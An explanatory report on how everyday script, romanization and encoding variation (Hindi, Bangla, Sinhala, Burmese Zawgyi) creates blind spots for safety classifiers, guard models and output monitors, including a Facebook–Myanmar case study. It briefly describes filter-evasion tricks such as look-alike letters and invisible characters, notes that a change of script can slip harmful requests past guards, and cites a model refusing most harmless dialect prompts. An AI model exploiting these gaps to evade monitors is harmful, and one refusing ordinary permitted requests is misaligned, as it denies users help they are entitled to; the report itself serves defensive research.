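# Encodings, scripts and spellings in everyday use as a blind spot for AI safety classifiers

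## One language in several written forms, and the systems that must read them

Many languages have more than one written form online, and Hindi is a typical case. In Devanagari, its official script, "it is necessary" is written यह ज़रूरी है. Many Hindi speakers type the same sentence in Latin letters, as *ye jaruri hai* or *yeh zaroori hai*, or use an English word in the middle, as in *yeh necessary hai*. A Hindi speaker reads all four as the same sentence, but a computer receives four different strings of numbers, and the Devanagari string shares only the number for the space with the others.

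| Written form | Text | First five numbers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devanagari | यह ज़रूरी है | 2351, 2361, 32, 2332, 2364 | 12 |
| Latin letters | ye jaruri hai | 121, 101, 32, 106, 97 | 13 |
| Latin letters, another spelling | yeh zaroori hai | 121, 101, 104, 32, 122 | 15 |
| Mixed with English | yeh necessary hai | 121, 101, 104, 32, 110 | 17 |

Two Latin spellings are a small sample. *Bollyrics* (2020), a paper on generating song lyrics in romanized Hindi, counts 64 for this sentence. A writer chooses between two options in six places (*ye* or *yeh*, *j* or *z*, *u* or *oo* and so on), which gives 2⁶ = 64 spellings. One of the options, *hain* for *hai*, is strictly the plural verb, so the count is slightly too high.

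People read this variation with little effort, but software must be designed to handle it. Safety classifiers, which sort text into harmful and harmless, now screen much of what people write to each other and to chatbots. Developers typically build and evaluate them on standard-script text, as *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) points out for Bangla (Bengali), a language with roughly 250 million speakers. A message in another written form may therefore resemble little or nothing in a classifier's training data.

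### From a letter to its bytes

The first letter of the Devanagari sentence, य, is a character, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines as the smallest piece of written language that carries meaning. The Consortium maintains Unicode, a standard meant to give every character in every writing system a number, called its code point. The code point for य is 2351, which programmers usually write in base sixteen as U+092F.

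The shape drawn on the screen is a glyph, and a font is a collection of glyphs. Switching from one Devanagari font to another changes the glyph for य but not its code point.

To store or send the letter य, a computer has to turn its code point, 2351, into bytes, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255. UTF-8, which about 99% of websites now use, represents each code point with one to four bytes. It turns य into the three bytes 224, 164 and 175, while Latin *y* takes one byte, 121. *Character encodings*, an explainer from W3C, the main standards body for the web, distinguishes a coded character set, which assigns numbers to characters, from an encoding, which maps those numbers to bytes. In ordinary usage "encoding" covers both steps, and that wider sense suits the subject better because a mismatch at either step garbles the text. W3C's *Character Sets and Encodings* compares an encoding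 to a key, and reading text with the wrong key produces the wrong characters. For example, a program that reads the three bytes of य as ISO 8859-1, an older Western European convention with one byte per character, displays à¤¯.

A text classifier receives the numbers that encode characters, not their glyphs, so two messages that look the same to a person can be different inputs.

### Six kinds of everyday variation

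Competing encodings assign different characters to the same numbers. This was normal before Unicode, when organizations drew up their own character sets, some for Western Europe, some for a single Asian language, and some rather ad hoc. Most are no longer in everyday use. Of those that are, Zawgyi has mattered most for moderation. It is a Burmese font and encoding that uses Unicode's Myanmar code points with different meanings, so software built for Unicode misreads it.

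Unicode also allows different sequences that look alike. The letter Ç can be one code point, or a plain C followed by a separate code point for the cedilla. The ज़ in the Hindi sentence can likewise be a single code point (U+095B), or the undotted letter followed by a dot (U+091C, U+093C). The table above uses the second form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) treats such pairs as canonically equivalent and specifies a procedure that converts both to one sequence. This is a simple case of normalization, the conversion of different written forms to one standard form before processing. The procedure does not convert Arabic yeh (U+064A) and Persian yeh (U+06CC) to one form, because Unicode encodes them as separate letters. The two look identical at the start or in the middle of a word and differ only in their dots at the end. People who type Persian produce both,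 depending on the keyboard.

Some languages have two established scripts, each with its own settled spelling. Serbian speakers learn both alphabets at school and can write "good day" as Добар дан or *Dobar dan*. Punjabi speakers mostly use the Gurmukhi script (ਪੰਜਾਬੀ) in India and the Perso-Arabic script Shahmukhi (پنجابی) in Pakistan. A resource for such a language can still cover only one of the two scripts. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dakshina, a dataset of 12 languages whose Punjabi text comes only from Wikipedia pages in Gurmukhi.

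Romanized text is written in Latin letters instead of the language's native script. Mandarin has a standard romanization system, pinyin, but the South Asian languages have none in common use. Each writer spells words roughly as they sound, so spellings vary with region, accent and whim. Roark and colleagues cite a blog's comment thread in which the Hindi word भ्रष्टाचार, "corruption", appears as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) gives *kia*, *kya* and *keeya* as spellings of the Urdu word for "what".

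For the Dakshina dataset, native speakers wrote words from their language in Latin letters, then gave any other spellings they could think of. They produced an average of 1.8 spellings per Hindi word, 3.8 per Bengali word and 4.2 per Urdu word. These averages depend partly on how many alternatives the annotators chose to offer, so they are a poor guide to which language varies most, but they do show that a single "correct" romanization is the exception. Romanized text is also widely used. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of Indians who use it with digital systems in the hundreds of millions, and cites a set of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi was romanized.

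Code-mixed text combines words of two or more languages in one message, such as *yeh necessary hai*. English is commonly mixed in because it is a shared language across South Asia, but Bangla speakers also mix in Hindi and Urdu. It isn't always clear which language a word belongs to. *Main*, for example, is both an English word and a common spelling of the Hindi for "I". Loanwords add to the difficulty because a writer may spell an English word by ear. Dakshina's Tamil annotators romanized the Tamil form of "temple" as *temple* three times and as *tempil* once.

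Informal spelling occurs in every script, including those with dictionaries. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) catalogues the spelling habits of people who post in Hindi and English. They double a long vowel (*khaaya*), capitalize it (*khAya*) or leave it unmarked (*khaya*). They spell words as they pronounce them in their own accent, so *shapat* becomes *sapat*. Some drop most vowels and keep just enough consonants for a reader to guess the word. In Devanagari they leave off dots, writing आजाद for आज़ाद ("free").

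Real messages can combine several of these kinds of variation. For example, people write dialectal Arabic in Arabic script and often in Latin letters too, and neither form has a standard spelling that a system converting between them could rely on.

### Four systems that read the text

A platform's content filter processes users' posts, such as comments or captions, and outputs a label or a score, such as the estimated probability that a post is hate speech. Based on the result, the platform may remove the post, show it to fewer people or pass it to a human moderator. The simplest filters search for words on a banned list. Others are classifiers that developers have trained on human-labeled posts. Both kinds have to process text in whatever form users write it.

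Guard models do a similar job for chatbots. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. When it screens prompts, it runs before the chatbot responds. Some guard models give more detailed labels. Llama Guard, one of the early ones, sorts by a fixed list of hazards, and WildGuard judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Kabir and colleagues trained a classifier to grade prompts on four levels: safe, offensive (such as an insult with no request for help), harmful (a request for lower- or medium-risk assistance) and severe. An operator can block everything above a chosen level.

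In refusal training, developers train the chatbot itself, rather than a separate component, on harmful requests paired with the responses they want, until it declines such requests. The model outputs either an answer or a refusal, with no label to inspect, so anyone counting its errors has to read and judge its responses. The judgment depends on the request. In the Bangla tests, the right response to a severe prompt was a refusal, a safe redirection or information strictly limited to reducing harm, while a merely offensive prompt still deserved a useful reply.

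An output monitor is a classifier or model that checks what another model has written. It reads the answer, sometimes along with the request or the model's written reasoning, and produces a label, a score or an alert. The operator can then withhold the answer or call in a person. The monitored model determines the written form of its answers, and it doesn't reliably use the form its instructions specify. Sharma and colleagues had four models render 142 English exchanges in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, and explicitly told them to use only Latin letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to native script in 24 of its 142 Telugu responses, sometimes for whole paragraphs. Qwen3.5-35B never did that, but it returned 16 of its Telugu responses as unchanged English. A monitor that handles only the expected form would have trouble with both.

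### Missed harm and false alarms

Each of these systems can go wrong in two directions, and two rates describe how often:

- Miss rate = unsafe items labelled safe ÷ all unsafe items
- False alarm rate = safe items labelled unsafe ÷ all safe items

The miss rate and the false alarm rate have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other. Kabir and colleagues, who call the miss rate the "unsafe-as-safe rate", tested six general-purpose language models as classifiers on 1,351 unsafe prompts and 698 safe ones. On the Bangla-script version, the models had an average miss rate of 47.0% and an average false alarm rate of 0.8%, so each model let through about 635 unsafe prompts and flagged about six safe ones on average. The false alarm rate would probably be higher with more difficult safe prompts. Of the 698 used, 576 are product complaints that the researchers turned into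 customer-support requests by template, and a complaint about a late parcel is easier to classify than a harmless question about medicines or the news.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's errors come from complying with harmful prompts or refusing harmless ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), another study of Bangla in several written forms, found two models with 48.4% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate in every form. They complied with every harmful prompt, so all of their correct responses were to harmless ones. A third model, TigerLLM-9B, had 71.0% accuracy on dialect prompts and no successful attacks, but it refused 60.0% of the harmless dialect prompts.

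When a classifier outputs a score, the operator chooses the threshold above which text counts as unsafe. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. A threshold tuned on one written form may not suit another. If romanized text tends to get lower scores than the same text in native script, the classifier will miss more unsafe romanized text at the same threshold. If it tends to get higher scores, more harmless romanized text will be flagged. To tell which has happened, testers run a paired test, giving the system the same items in several written forms so that only the form differs. *BanglaShield* has three versions of each prompt, which makes such a test possible.

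### Everyday variation and deliberate disguise

People who want to get past a filter also change how their text is written. They swap Latin *a* for the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, put digits in place of letters, or insert invisible characters into a banned word. Much of the work on robustness concerns tricks like these. Romanized Hindi and unusual spellings differ from these tricks in ways that affect both how to measure a classifier's failures and how to fix them.

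People who write in everyday forms are not trying to hide anything. *Script Gap* (2025) studied WhatsApp messages, in native and Latin script, that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to an Indian maternal health organization. They asked about pregnancy and newborn babies, writing as they would to anyone. Whole populations share such forms, whereas a disguise is often the invention of one person or a small group and loses its value once the filter's developers learn of it. Most important, nearly all messages written in everyday forms are harmless.

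A filter can reasonably treat an invisible character in the middle of an English swear word as evidence of bad intent, but Latin letters in a Bangla message are not evidence of intent at all. Rules meant to catch disguised text can also flag ordinary writing. Standard Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, inside many common words, and a rule against look-alike letters would flag anyone whose keyboard produces the Arabic yeh.

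Deliberate evasion and everyday variation in writing overlap as problems when a filter misses harmful requests. An attacker needs no special skill to exploit an everyday form that the filter reads badly. Kabir and colleagues note that changing the form can get a request past a filter whether the user is an adversary or just someone writing Bangla in the usual way. A miss rate on romanized prompts is therefore relevant to both groups.

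False alarms fall almost entirely on ordinary users, who far outnumber people sending harmful messages. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of a million romanized messages are harmful and that a filter has a false alarm rate of 5%. It will flag 49,500 harmless messages, nearly five times the total number of harmful ones. Tests with the Bangla dialect prompts showed the same burden. *BanglaVeilGuard* reports that with a guard in front of the models, attacks in dialect succeeded at most 7.1% of the time, but accuracy on dialect prompts was still the lowest of any form, between 64.5% and 71.4%. The samples were small, but most of the remaining errors were refusals of harmless requests, so the added safety burdened speakers of regional dialects who had ordinary questions.

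## Zawgyi and Unicode: how two encodings hindered moderation in Myanmar

For more than a decade, Burmese, the main language of Myanmar, had two incompatible encodings. Most people in the country used Zawgyi, while software from abroad generally expected Unicode. During that time Facebook became the country's dominant online platform, and people used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the army's campaign against them in 2017. Facebook said the encoding was one reason its systems struggled to find such posts. It has not published what share of them its systems missed in either encoding, so the size of the effect has to be judged from indirect evidence.

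### Why Zawgyi arose and spread

Unicode has included the Myanmar script since 1999, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar* FAQ, but the early version was hard to implement. Burmese writes some consonants, such as the *r* in *mr-*, as small signs called medials, which are attached to another letter. Unicode at first had no code points for medials, so software had to recognize a joining character followed by an ordinary letter and work out how to draw the pair.

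*Proposal to encode seven additional Myanmar characters in the UCS* (2006) asked ISO/IEC JTC1/SC2/WG2, the international committee that works alongside Unicode, to encode medial consonants as separate characters. Its backers, who included the Myanmar Language Commission, knew of only one complete implementation of the old model outside Myanmar and described all implementations inside the country as experimental. Unicode made the change in version 5.1, in 2008.

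By then people were already using Zawgyi. Its developer, Ye Myat Thu, told Frontier Myanmar in *Zawgyi to Unicode* that when the first Zawgyi font came out in 2006, Unicode could not support the medials. Unicode could in fact represent them, but hardly any software could display the result. Zawgyi got around this by giving many shapes their own code points. It has eight for medial *r*, and the typist picks the one that looks right, whereas Unicode now has one and leaves the font to fit the sign to its letter.

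Under international sanctions, Windows had no Burmese support, and the easiest fix was to install Zawgyi, which was free. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate* (2019) says people typed Burmese in Latin letters in chat rooms, called "Myanglish", before learning Zawgyi in internet cafes in the late 2000s. Ye Myat Thu also attributes Zawgyi's spread to the monk-led protests of 2007 and Cyclone Nargis, when people urgently wanted to publish and read news in Burmese.

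Zawgyi then became the default through mobile phones. After the government opened the telecoms market in 2013, SIM cards fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Android did not support Burmese before version 4.4, as Dimagi's *Myanmar* notes, so local shops put Zawgyi on new phones, and some manufacturers shipped it as the main font. Users could not replace it on most phones. Windows and Mac computers had supported Burmese in Unicode since 2011, but by the time phones spread, messages between a person who switched and friends who had not would have appeared garbled to both.

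### One word in two encodings

The Burmese word for "road" is လမ်း. Google's *Tools for processing font encodings used in Myanmar*, the instructions for a converter, uses the word's last three characters, မ်း, as its example.

| Character | Zawgyi | Unicode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The letter *m* | U+1019 | U+1019 |
| The sign that cancels the vowel after *m* | U+1039 | U+103A |
| The tone mark | U+1038 | U+1038 |

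A Burmese consonant carries the vowel *a* unless another sign changes or cancels it. The canceling sign, called the killer, is the small hook above the *m*. Both sequences look the same on screen when each is displayed in its matching font.

In Unicode, however, U+1039 is an instruction to put the next consonant underneath the previous one, as Hosken explains in *Representing Myanmar in Unicode*. In ပတ္တာ ("hinge"), for example, one *t* sits below another. A program that reads the Zawgyi sequence as Unicode gets an *m*, an instruction to stack a consonant, and then a tone mark, which is not a consonant. Conversely, U+103A is the killer in Unicode and medial *y* in Zawgyi, so a Zawgyi phone displays the Unicode sequence as an *m* with a *y* attached.

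The Unicode Consortium's *Zawgyi_my.txt*, a file of conversion rules, shows the same displacement in five consecutive signs:

| Sign | Main Zawgyi code point | Unicode code point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killer | U+1039 | U+103A |
| Medial *y* | U+103A | U+103B |
| Medial *r* | U+103B | U+103C |
| Medial *w* | U+103C | U+103D |
| Medial *h* | U+103D | U+103E |

Zawgyi was closer to the Unicode standard when it first appeared. In 2006 Unicode still encoded the killer as U+1039 followed by an invisible character, and the code points from U+103A to U+103E were unassigned. The 2008 revision assigned them to the killer and the four medials, each one place away from its position in Zawgyi.

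Zawgyi also allows several character sequences for one visible word. The vowel sign *e* appears to the left of its consonant but is pronounced after it. Unicode always stores it after the consonant, while Zawgyi text may have it on either side. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, an engineering post from September 2019, compares this to a script in which CAT and CTA look identical. Marks above and below a letter can also be typed in different orders. In ငို ("cry"), one vowel sign sits above the letter and another below it, and a reader cannot tell which the writer typed first. The conversion rules put such marks into a fixed order and delete accidental repeats.

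Zawgyi needs more code points for Burmese than Unicode does because it encodes extra shapes. *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), a set of slides on Google's work with the language, gives totals of 80 in Unicode and 160 in Zawgyi. Zawgyi takes the extra code points from those that Unicode uses for other languages of Myanmar. U+1060 is a Mon sign in Unicode and a small *k* under another letter in Zawgyi. U+1062 is a Karen vowel in Unicode and a small *g* in Zawgyi, and U+1082, the Shan medial *w* in Unicode, is one of Zawgyi's eight forms of medial *r*. People therefore can't write these languages properly in Zawgyi, and no single font can display both encodings correctly.

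### Effects on search, word lists and classifiers

Carr and colleagues report that in mid-2017 a Google search for Myanmar's name, မြန်မာနိုင်ငံ, returned about 3 million results when typed in Unicode and 100,000 when typed in Zawgyi. The two versions of the query each have 13 code points and differ at only five positions. Google indexed pages in Unicode, but most queries were in Zawgyi and so failed to match. Google did try to recognize and convert Zawgyi pages, but its handwritten rules worked badly and sometimes mangled pages in Mon or Shan.

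A filter that searches for banned words has the same problem. An entry for လမ်း in Unicode will not match the same word in Zawgyi. A second entry in Zawgyi would fix that for this word, but a word with several marks may need an entry for each order in which people type the marks.

Some words, usually those with few marks, are identical in both encodings. One is ကုလား (*kalar*), a slur that appears in many of the posts against the Rohingya. The conversion rules leave all five of its code points unchanged, so a simple word list could have found the slur in either encoding, but few of the words around it.

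A classifier trained only on Unicode text learns that U+103A marks the end of a syllable, but in Zawgyi the same code point often appears near the start of one. Training on both encodings helps only if the developers have enough labeled posts in each. Zawgyi also allows a single word to be encoded as several different character sequences, which leaves fewer training examples of each sequence. Facebook gave this as a reason its classifiers were hard to train. From about September 2018, it converted all posts to Unicode before classifying them.

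The mismatch also affected users, because Facebook's Unicode help pages and reporting instructions appeared garbled on Zawgyi phones. Su's *Update on Myanmar*, a company statement from August 2018, listed font display among the reasons for the low reporting rate for Burmese posts, along with poor reporting tools and users' unfamiliarity with the rules. Zawgyi therefore weakened both automated detection and the user reports Facebook was relying on to catch what its software missed.

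### How common Zawgyi was

Google classified 78.7% of incoming queries from mid-2017 as strongly Zawgyi, 0.9% as strongly Unicode and 20.5% as uncertain. Most of the uncertain queries came out of the converter unchanged, and only about 3% posed a real problem, so the uncertain group was not mostly unrecognized Unicode.

In August 2018, Facebook said that over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi. Frontier Myanmar gave an estimate of about 90% of device users in September 2019. The three figures count different things (queries, phones and users), but they all suggest that a classifier that worked only on Unicode Burmese would have suited a small minority of what people in Myanmar wrote.

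### Facebook's record during the violence against the Rohingya

*Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation published in August 2018, gives the fullest account. By then about 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country. Reuters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, nearly all in Burmese. Some called their targets dogs or maggots, and others urged people to shoot them or burn them alive. Facebook's rules already banned violent and dehumanizing attacks on ethnic groups, yet some of this material had been online for up to six years. When Reuters pointed out some of the posts, Facebook removed them and agreed that they all broke its rules.

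Facebook had very few people who could read Burmese. Reuters found that two Burmese speakers were reviewing problem posts in early 2015, and around four later that year, when Myanmar had 7.3 million active users. In June 2018, Facebook still had no employees in Myanmar, but about 60 Burmese speakers worked at its main monitoring operation, which it had outsourced to Accenture in Kuala Lumpur. The country then had 18 million active users, so the number of users per reviewer had fallen from roughly 1.8 million to 300,000.

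Facebook had also received warnings. In March 2015, more than a dozen employees attended a talk on Facebook and anti-Muslim violence in Myanmar at the company's California headquarters. Two months later Madden, a tech entrepreneur, gave another talk there and showed a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi, Myanmar's best-known politician, in a Muslim headscarf. Madden said the purpose was "to sound the alarm".

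In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, as Time reported, and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. According to Silicon Republic, the mission's report that August called the company's response "slow and ineffective" but acknowledged recent improvement. Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow".

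As evidence of progress, Facebook cited the share of removed hate speech that it had found before anyone reported it. Su gave this as 13% for the last quarter of 2017 and 52% for the second quarter of 2018. In the third quarter it reached 63%, and Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content, according to Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*. These percentages cover only what Facebook removed, and the miss rate could be low or very high because nobody knows how many hateful posts stayed up.

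### How much the encoding explains

Zawgyi probably hindered automated detection. A Facebook official told Reuters that the company's systems had trouble interpreting Burmese script because of the way fonts rendered it, which made slurs and other hate speech hard to identify. Reuters, in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, also gave this difficulty as part of the reason Facebook relied so heavily on user reports. Google had run into the same obstacle in search and, unlike Facebook, had no comparable scandal for which a technical excuse would be convenient.

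Facebook's software had weaknesses besides its handling of the encoding. In May 2018 Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote that "our technology still doesn't work that well" for detecting hate speech. In Myanmar, Facebook's translation feature turned a post calling for the killing of every *kalar* in the country into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, and it soon withdrew Burmese translation, according to The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report*. Zawgyi may have contributed to the mistranslation, but a system can also mistranslate text in a standard encoding.

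The share of removed hate speech that Facebook found on its own had quadrupled by mid-2018, when over 90% of phones still used Zawgyi and a few months before the company began converting all posts with its new tools. Facebook credited the gain to investment in staff and detection technology, which suggests that moderation could improve considerably before the encoding problem was solved. However, Facebook already had an older, less accurate converter, which may account for some of the gain.

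Other failures had nothing to do with encoding. In one case Reuters describes, a user reported a photo of an aid worker in a post that called him "a traitor to the nation". Facebook replied that the photo did not break its rules. Activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the user had reported the photo and not the comment above it. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) covers a more serious case, in which the target was a human rights worker and the complaints came from the UN. People had already alerted Facebook to both posts, so software did not have to find them. The Reuters collection also included pornographic anti-Muslim images, which look the same whichever Burmese font a phone has.

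Facebook's policy also limited moderation. The company began removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence only after it had become clear that false news was inciting violence in Myanmar. Before then, a false rumor might have stayed up even if a filter or reviewer had read it correctly.

The evidence shows that Zawgyi hindered automated detection and user reporting, but it is a poor explanation for Facebook's record as a whole. It doesn't explain why a platform with millions of users had only four people to read their language, or why warnings in 2015 changed so little. Facebook's slow response to Zawgyi looks like part of the same neglect. The encoding was already in general use when Facebook became popular in Myanmar, around 2010, but the company didn't begin running all posts through a converter until some eight years later.

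### After the 2019 switch

Myanmar's government and technology industry set October 1, 2019 as the date for making Unicode the default. Government departments had finished their own move that April, but the information ministry's email to Frontier Myanmar about the switch was still in Zawgyi. An IT specialist quoted in Frontier's report expected many people to change within three months and some not to change at all. Facebook supported the switch, and a spokesperson predicted that having all posts in Unicode would have "a big impact" on how much harmful content its tools could find.

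To ease the transition, Facebook and Messenger automatically converted posts and messages to the encoding the reader's phone used. That service has apparently ended. Saw Aung Myin (2025) wrote in an update to an online petition that the end of conversion had been announced in June 2025 and that it was off by late July. A statement from Meta, Facebook's parent company, would be stronger evidence. The update also covers only what users see and does not mention the separate conversion step for Facebook's classifiers.

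It is unclear how much Zawgyi is still used. The estimates of around 90% predate the switch, and no newer figure seems to have replaced them.

Hate speech against the Rohingya continues. In *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar identified 612 posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to permit or require restrictions. Of these, 301 were on Telegram, 232 on Facebook and 79 on TikTok. The group tested moderation only on Facebook, where it monitored each post for a month, reported those still online and appealed every rejected report.

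| Stage | Facebook posts removed | Posts still online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a month of observation | 132 | 100 (43%) |
| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 (42%) |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 (36%) |

Other users may have reported some of the 132 posts that were removed early, and authors may have deleted others, so the count does not measure Facebook's automated detection. The sample is also not representative, because the researchers found posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, and left out the most dangerous ones, which they reported at once. The later stages are easier to interpret. Facebook accepted only three of 100 reports about posts that the group considered clear violations.

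Human Rights Myanmar does not mention encoding, and its results give no reason to blame Zawgyi for these failures. Its evidence points toward procedure and policy. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The group suspects that some cases reached a deadline and closed without a proper review, though it could not confirm this.

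It also notes that Facebook announced in January 2025 that it would scale back proactive moderation. The company's worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether that change kept the 84 posts online, because Facebook does not publish enforcement figures by country.

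## What a change of written form does inside a tokenizer and a model

A word list misses a word written in Zawgyi because the list is compared with the text by code point. Chatbots, guard models and many newer content filters use language models, which receive text through a tokenizer. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned list of values for each number and calculates its output from those values. A change of written form therefore changes which tokens the model receives, and the model may have learned much less about the new ones.

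### How a tokenizer cuts a sentence

Most tokenizers give common words their own token and build rarer words from pieces. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, finds the pieces by counting. Suppose the training text contains only *bath* (five times), *path* (three times) and *the* (four times).

1. Every letter starts as a token. The most frequent pair of neighbors is *t* and *h*, with 12 occurrences, so *th* becomes a token.
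2. The method counts again. The most frequent pair is now *a* and *th*, with eight, so *ath* becomes a token.
3. The next is *b* and *ath*, with five, so *bath* becomes a token.

A real tokenizer of this kind keeps merging until its vocabulary reaches a set size, such as about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. It then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

Some letters are absent from the training text or too rare in it to get their own token. Older tokenizers replaced them with an "unknown" marker, which lost them entirely. With byte fallback, the tokenizer splits such a letter into its UTF-8 bytes. Each of the 256 possible byte values has its own token, so the tokenizer can represent any text. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from bytes instead of letters, which has much the same effect on rare scripts.

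Rajapakse and Weerasinghe (2026), in *Script Sensitivity*, use the example *amma bath uyanawa*, "Mother is cooking rice", in Sinhala, a language that about 22 million people speak in Sri Lanka. In Sinhala script it is අම්මා බත් උයනවා. The toy tokenizer above, with byte fallback, cuts the two forms like this:

| Meaning | Sinhala script | Tokens | Romanized | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
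| mother | අම්මා | 15 bytes: 224, 182, 133, … | amma | a, m, m, a |
| rice | බත් | 9 bytes: 224, 182, 182, … | bath | bath |
| is cooking | උයනවා | 15 bytes: 224, 182, 139, … | uyanawa | u, y, a, n, a, w, a |

That makes 39 tokens in one form and 12 in the other, with none in common. A better tokenizer would use fewer tokens, but they still wouldn't overlap. UTF-8 encodes plain Latin letters as bytes below 128 and Sinhala letters only as bytes of 128 or above, so a token containing letters from one script can't match a token containing letters from the other. The two forms can share only spaces, and many tokenizers attach those to the following word.

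Rajapakse and Weerasinghe found that tokenizers cut *uyanawa* into *uy*, *an* and *awa*, but keep *bath*, the romanized Sinhala word for rice, whole because it is also an English word. The model therefore receives the same token for both words and has to use context to tell them apart. A tokenizer may also cut *kohomada*, *kohomd* and *kohomde*, all spellings of කොහොමද ("how"), in different ways.

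Some tokenizers represent native script with ordinary tokens instead of breaking it into bytes. XLM-R, Facebook's 2019 multilingual model, has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. Its instructions, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale (XLM-RoBERTa)*, show the Hindi for "hello world", नमस्ते दुनिया, as three tokens, numbered 68700, 97883 and 29405. The English *Hello world!* also takes three. But covering many scripts this well requires a large vocabulary, which takes more parameters. Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MIXAR* that the values stored for each token take up about 23 million parameters in total in an English-only model like BERT and 620 million in Qwen3-8B.

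Zawgyi gives a model familiar tokens in unfamiliar roles, whereas romanized text gives it different tokens for the same word. The Burmese word for "road", လမ်း, takes 12 bytes in either encoding, and only the last byte of the killer differs (185 in Zawgyi, 186 in Unicode). If a tokenizer falls back to bytes, 11 of the 12 tokens are the same.

A model can also do without a tokenizer. Hu and colleagues trained one that reads text as an image, in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. On a topic-classification test in 14 languages absent from its training data, its best version averaged 29.9, against 26.2 for a tokenizer-based model trained on the same corpus, though it did worse on a few languages, including Hindi. Such a model would receive the same input for two code point sequences that look identical. Romanization would still be a problem, because බත් and *bath* look nothing alike. The model might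 not help with Zawgyi either, because the researchers' software always draws text with the same few fonts and would probably garble Zawgyi as a Unicode phone does.

### What training corpora contain

A model can learn that two sets of tokens mean the same thing if its training text contains enough of both. Much of that text usually comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The older corpora built from this archive are the best documented, and they treated written forms in different ways.

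For a 2019 translation contest, a Facebook team collected about 28 million distinct lines of Burmese, mostly from Common Crawl. The text was in both Unicode and Zawgyi, and the team used Google's converter to turn all of the Zawgyi into Unicode (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2019, *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission*).

XLM-R's developers kept the two encodings apart instead. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) lists Burmese twice, with 15 million tokens in one set and 56 million in the other. The paper doesn't label the sets by encoding, but the model's instructions call one of them "Burmese zawgyi font". The larger set is almost certainly the Zawgyi one, because a later attempt to recreate the data has a similar ratio of about four to one. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CC-100* lists that version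 as 178 MB of Zawgyi and 46 MB of other Burmese. XLM-R was therefore probably trained on far more Burmese in Zawgyi than in Unicode.

The XLM-R data also had separate romanized sets for five South Asian languages, all much smaller than their native-script counterparts:

| Language | Native script (million tokens) | Romanized (million tokens) | Romanized as a share of native |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
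| Hindi | 1,715 | 88 | 5% |
| Tamil | 595 | 36 | 6% |
| Urdu | 730 | 85 | 12% |
| Bengali | 525 | 77 | 15% |
| Telugu | 249 | 39 | 16% |

These separate sets were unusual. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) reports that mC4, another large web corpus from the same period, has romanized text for six languages, of which only Hindi is South Asian. A quality review of those romanized sets was also unfavorable.

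MADLAD-400, a corpus of 419 languages that Google released in 2023, returned to converting Zawgyi text. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) report that they checked samples by eye and found vowel-canceling signs separated from their letters in several Asian scripts. Deleting stray spaces before the signs fixed the text in some languages, but not in Burmese or Mon. They traced the remaining errors to Zawgyi and converted every document that a detector scored as more than 50% likely to be in that encoding. This rule leaves Zawgyi text unconverted when the detector misses it, and it applies to whole documents, even those that quote comments in both encodings.

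When cleaning its translation data, the same project's team kept a sentence pair only if at least half the text on each side was in the expected script. The rule is reasonable because it catches mislabeled text, but it also discards romanized text, such as a correct Hindi sentence typed in Latin letters.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gaps remain but developers have begun to fill some with artificial text. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* reports that large multilingual corpora still mostly omit romanized text in India's 22 scheduled languages. Htet and Dras (2025), in *Myanmar XNLI*, warn that raw web datasets may still contain Burmese in non-Unicode encodings but don't measure how much.

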